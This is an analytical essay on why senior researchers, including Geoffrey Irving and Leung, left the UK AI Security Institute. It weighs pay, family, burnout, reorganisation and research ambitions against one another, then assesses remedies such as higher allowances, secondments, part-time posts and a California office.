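Irving's career is hard to explain by pay. He left DeepMind, which offers bonuses and shares in Alphabet, for a civil-service job that offers neither. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that he expected to have much more influence there than on a company's safety team, because few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy. At a company, he had also worried that his safety research might speed up AI development, and he was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall.

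Irving accepted lower pay in 2024 but could have tired of it by 2026, so his earlier choice doesn't show whether pay was a reason he left. Resolution hasn't published what its founders earn, but if Irving is on the highest salary in its adverts, he makes nearly five times AISI's maximum. At these salaries, working for a nonprofit may not involve a financial sacrifice.

Family is the more convincing explanation because it accounts for the location. Irving could have earned more without moving to Berkeley by joining an AI company in London. AISI has no office in California, so anyone who has to live there must give up a full-time job at the institute.

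In Leung's case, "personal circumstances" could mean almost anything. Someone trying to earn as much as possible would be unlikely to choose a part-time fellowship and an advisory role, but there is no good reason to infer more than that.

Pay could easily have mattered more to the rest of the alignment team. None of them has cited it publicly, but an offer of £204,000 in London or £340,700 in Berkeley would tempt anyone on AISI's pay scale. They also had other reasons to go, since their chief scientist was leaving with several colleagues and the new organisation would do the kind of research they had chosen.

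Irving treated pay as a secondary attraction when he talked to 80,000 Hours about recruiting mathematicians and computer scientists, spending several minutes on the research and how enjoyable it would be before adding that "we can pay them well". He was making a sales pitch, and a recruiter for a nonprofit may prefer to attract people who care mostly about the work. But his organisation evidently thinks pay matters to some extent, because it offers $451,000 to someone who can lead a research area.

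### Who fills the posts?

By October, five months after Irving's announcement, AISI was still looking for senior researchers. Its job board had eight entries:

- four expressions of interest, which are open invitations to apply and needn't correspond to an empty post. One was for a research director.
- two lead posts, one for an engineering team that works on how AI influences people and one for a new alignment workstream on the risks of AI agents.
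- two other technical jobs, a senior software engineer on the chemical and biological team and a researcher or engineer on the team that tests alignment methods by attacking them.

Two of the four definite jobs open at the AI Security Institute were lead posts, so it evidently needed senior people. That need could have come from growth as well as from departures. The alignment workstream could be new work, a way to replace people who went to Resolution, or both.

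Leung's departure left two important posts to fill. The Cabinet Office said only that the prime minister would get a new AI adviser "in due course", and it didn't name a new chief technology officer for the AI Security Institute (AISI). The departure was also awkward for recruitment, because AISI has listed working with the prime minister's AI adviser among the attractions of its jobs.

AISI has had less trouble filling its management posts. Its interim director in early 2026 was Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. In August the government appointed Henry de Zoete as director and Nate Burnikell as chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), from the end of November, lists both men as AISI's directors.

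De Zoete helped set up the institute, has advised the government on technology for years and founded a company that helped people find cheaper energy deals. He is an experienced leader, but he can't replace a chief scientist, who has to judge which research is worth doing. Counting him as Irving's successor would hide the gap in scientific leadership. It would also be unfair to call him "less experienced" than Irving, because their jobs are different.

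The government has also kept some of AISI's experience by moving people to other roles. Ollie Ilott, who ran the institute in its early years, took charge of the AI Taskforce in August, as Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported. Leung now advises the taskforce.

#### Empty posts without a pay problem

A government team can be short of staff even when many people apply. The Incubator for AI, which builds AI tools for the civil service, had 46 employees in June 2025, although ministers had promised 70. It spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in the previous financial year. Fudzilla, citing the Financial Times, reported that the department blamed recruitment delays and that recently advertised posts had attracted nearly 250 applications.

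The comparison is limited because the incubator hires engineers, and far fewer people could do the job of a research director at AISI. AISI can also hire some specialists faster than the normal civil-service rules allow. But the incubator's experience is a reason not to assume that an empty government post means the salary is too low.

### Other reasons to leave

#### Burnout

The Financial Times has reported burnout at AISI. Burnout could cause high turnover even if California attracted no one, because exhausted people may leave for any destination, including a job that pays less. Pay can still matter, since a researcher who would accept £145,000 for a manageable workload may not accept it if the hours are too long.

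When a team lead leaves, colleagues take on extra work until a successor arrives, and that may lead some of them to leave too.

#### Reorganisation

The new government abolished AISI's parent department in July 2026. According to Computer Weekly, Lionel Tarassenko warned the House of Lords that a new department would take 12 months to settle in, which he equated with three generations of leading AI models. He asked for reassurance that AISI could keep up its momentum.

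There are small signs of disruption. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to its request for a meeting, then offered a date when MPs would be away. During that period the department was abolished and a new director arrived.

The reorganisation can't explain Irving's decision, because he announced it in May. He also wrote that friction with the rest of government had in many ways decreased during his time at AISI. The reorganisation could have influenced people who left in the autumn, but nobody has said so publicly.

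#### The research itself

When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was largely giving up technical research to advise on policy, because he believed most of the work he cared about needed a company's models and computers. At AISI he concluded that he had been wrong. He now thinks companies' safety teams concentrate on too few approaches and that independent groups can try the others.

Resolution's founders wanted much more money for this than AISI's alignment work had. They aimed to raise $100 million to $150 million at the start, two and a half to four times the value of the Alignment Project. They considered joining an AI company but preferred to stay independent, partly so that they could say so loudly if they found that the problem was very hard.

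By this account, the founders left to build something that couldn't easily exist inside a government department. A higher salary at AISI wouldn't have changed that, though a larger research budget might have.

### Why people accept less, and when they stop

Economists call the pay that workers give up for a more attractive job a compensating differential. A researcher stays at AISI as long as

**AISI's take-home pay + the value of its other benefits ≥ the rival's take-home pay + the value of the rival's other benefits**

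Benefits other than pay include influence on policy, early access to models, colleagues, hours and a clear conscience, and each person values them differently. Take-home pay at the top of AISI's scale is about £61,000 a year lower than at the bottom of Anthropic's London range, so someone who turns down Anthropic for AISI must value AISI's other benefits at least that much more than Anthropic's.

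Suppose five researchers at the top of the scale have offers from Anthropic in London, and they put that extra value at £20,000, £40,000, £55,000, £70,000 and £100,000. With a gap of £61,000 after tax, the first three would leave and the last two would stay. If AISI gave everyone a raise worth £15,000 after tax, the gap would shrink to £46,000 and the researcher at £55,000 would stay too. The raise would change only that decision, since the first two would still leave and the last two would have stayed anyway.

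High-paying nonprofits compete strongly with AISI for researchers because they can offer many of the same benefits. A researcher who is uneasy about speeding up AI development may refuse Anthropic at almost any salary but have no such objection to Resolution, which sells no models and plans to publish most of its research. If working at Resolution seems about as worthwhile as working at AISI, pay can determine which one the researcher chooses. AISI could therefore lose more people to Resolution over a pay gap of £31,000 than to Anthropic over a gap of £61,000.

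AISI still has advantages over a nonprofit, because its staff meet ministers and can influence international agreements. Irving recalls being asked in his first days to check the technical wording of commitments that AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit. According to *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a summary of his 80,000 Hours interview, he still thinks company researchers could do more good in government or at independent nonprofits. But people who care most about mathematical research may put little value on access to ministers.

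### What Britain can gain from people who leave

Departures can also help Britain. Former staff know how AISI works, and they can pass on research, recommend recruits and explain the institute to people in California who have never dealt with the British government. Irving promised to keep advising AISI and to encourage candidates to apply. Wallich works at an American organisation and mentors researchers in Britain. If Resolution solves a problem that AISI's small alignment team couldn't, everyone, including Britain, would benefit.

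But these ties are less useful to AISI than a full-time leader. An adviser who gives half a day a week can't manage a team or always be available in a crisis. The ties also weaken as former colleagues change jobs, unless someone maintains them. And AISI could build many of the same ties without losing anyone, by working with outside researchers or sending its own staff on visits.

Resolution could give AISI a strong research partner, and its remote jobs could keep a few people in London who would otherwise have moved. But it will also recruit from the same small pool of experienced researchers as AISI, at salaries AISI can't match. If it reaches 60 staff in six months and even a tenth of them come from AISI, the institute would lose six experienced people in that time.

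### Which remedies fit?

#### Higher allowances

AISI could raise its top salary from £145,000 to £174,000 without special approval from the Treasury. The extra £29,000 would add about £15,400 a year to take-home pay. That would close half of the take-home gap with Resolution's remote L5 salary in London, but only a quarter of the gap with Anthropic's London minimum. It would make little difference to the gap with Resolution's Berkeley salary.

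The raise would cost about £33,400 per person including the employer's social contribution, or £667,000 a year for 20 senior researchers. If it reduced departures from four a year to three, AISI would be spending £667,000 to keep one person, nearly four times that person's salary. That could still be worth it for someone who leads a critical team. Offering larger allowances only for the skills that rivals most want would be cheaper, but colleagues might resent it, and AISI would have to avoid rewarding people merely for threatening to leave.

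Higher allowances fit the alignment researchers who had a choice between two mission-driven employers. They wouldn't have removed the reasons Irving and Leung gave.

#### Secondments

AISI already takes people on secondment, and its advert on Jobs Radar mentions different benefits for them. The researcher's own employer can keep paying much of the salary, so secondments suit a vacancy such as research director, where AISI needs someone with long experience soon and may not find a permanent candidate at the salary it offers. Secondments don't help AISI keep its own staff, and the researcher returns to their employer after a year or two.

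Conflicts of interest limit who can join AISI on loan. A researcher seconded from Anthropic might see a rival's unreleased model, or have to report a flaw in Anthropic's own. Matt Clifford's role at Anthropic raised similar concerns. Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, asked ministers what would stop Clifford from sharing commercially valuable information from the public research agency he chaired. She also asked when a conflict becomes too serious to manage by recusal from particular decisions. Secondments from universities or nonprofits would cause fewer of these problems, but AISI would probably have to pay more of the salary.

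AISI could also lend people out. A researcher who wants to try a theoretical project in Berkeley could spend a year there with a guaranteed job to come back to. Some wouldn't return, but a few of those might have resigned anyway.

#### Part-time posts

Part-time work best suits people who would otherwise leave for family or personal reasons, and AISI has already used it to keep Irving as an adviser and Leung as vice-chair. This preserves their knowledge and contacts at low cost, but AISI still has to find a full-time chief scientist and chief technology officer. A job share between two experienced people would fill a senior post completely, and might attract parents who would never apply for it alone. Part-time hours could also help some staff recover from burnout, as long as AISI cuts their workload as well as their hours.

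#### Jobs in California

A senior job in the San Francisco office that the government announced in 2024 would have been the most direct way to keep someone in Irving's position. An office there could keep researchers who have to move for a partner or a parent, and would put them close to the companies whose models they test. AISI would have to protect confidential material abroad and decide whether to pay London salaries in a city where they buy less. Irving also wanted to start his own organisation, so he might have left anyway.

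#### Fewer combined posts

Giving one person two full-time jobs creates a risk that no pay reform would fix. When Leung stepped back, the prime minister lost an adviser and AISI lost its chief technology officer on the same day. Separate appointments, each with a deputy who already knows the work, would make any single departure less damaging. They would also reduce senior staff's hours, which may do more than a raise to keep people who are close to burning out.
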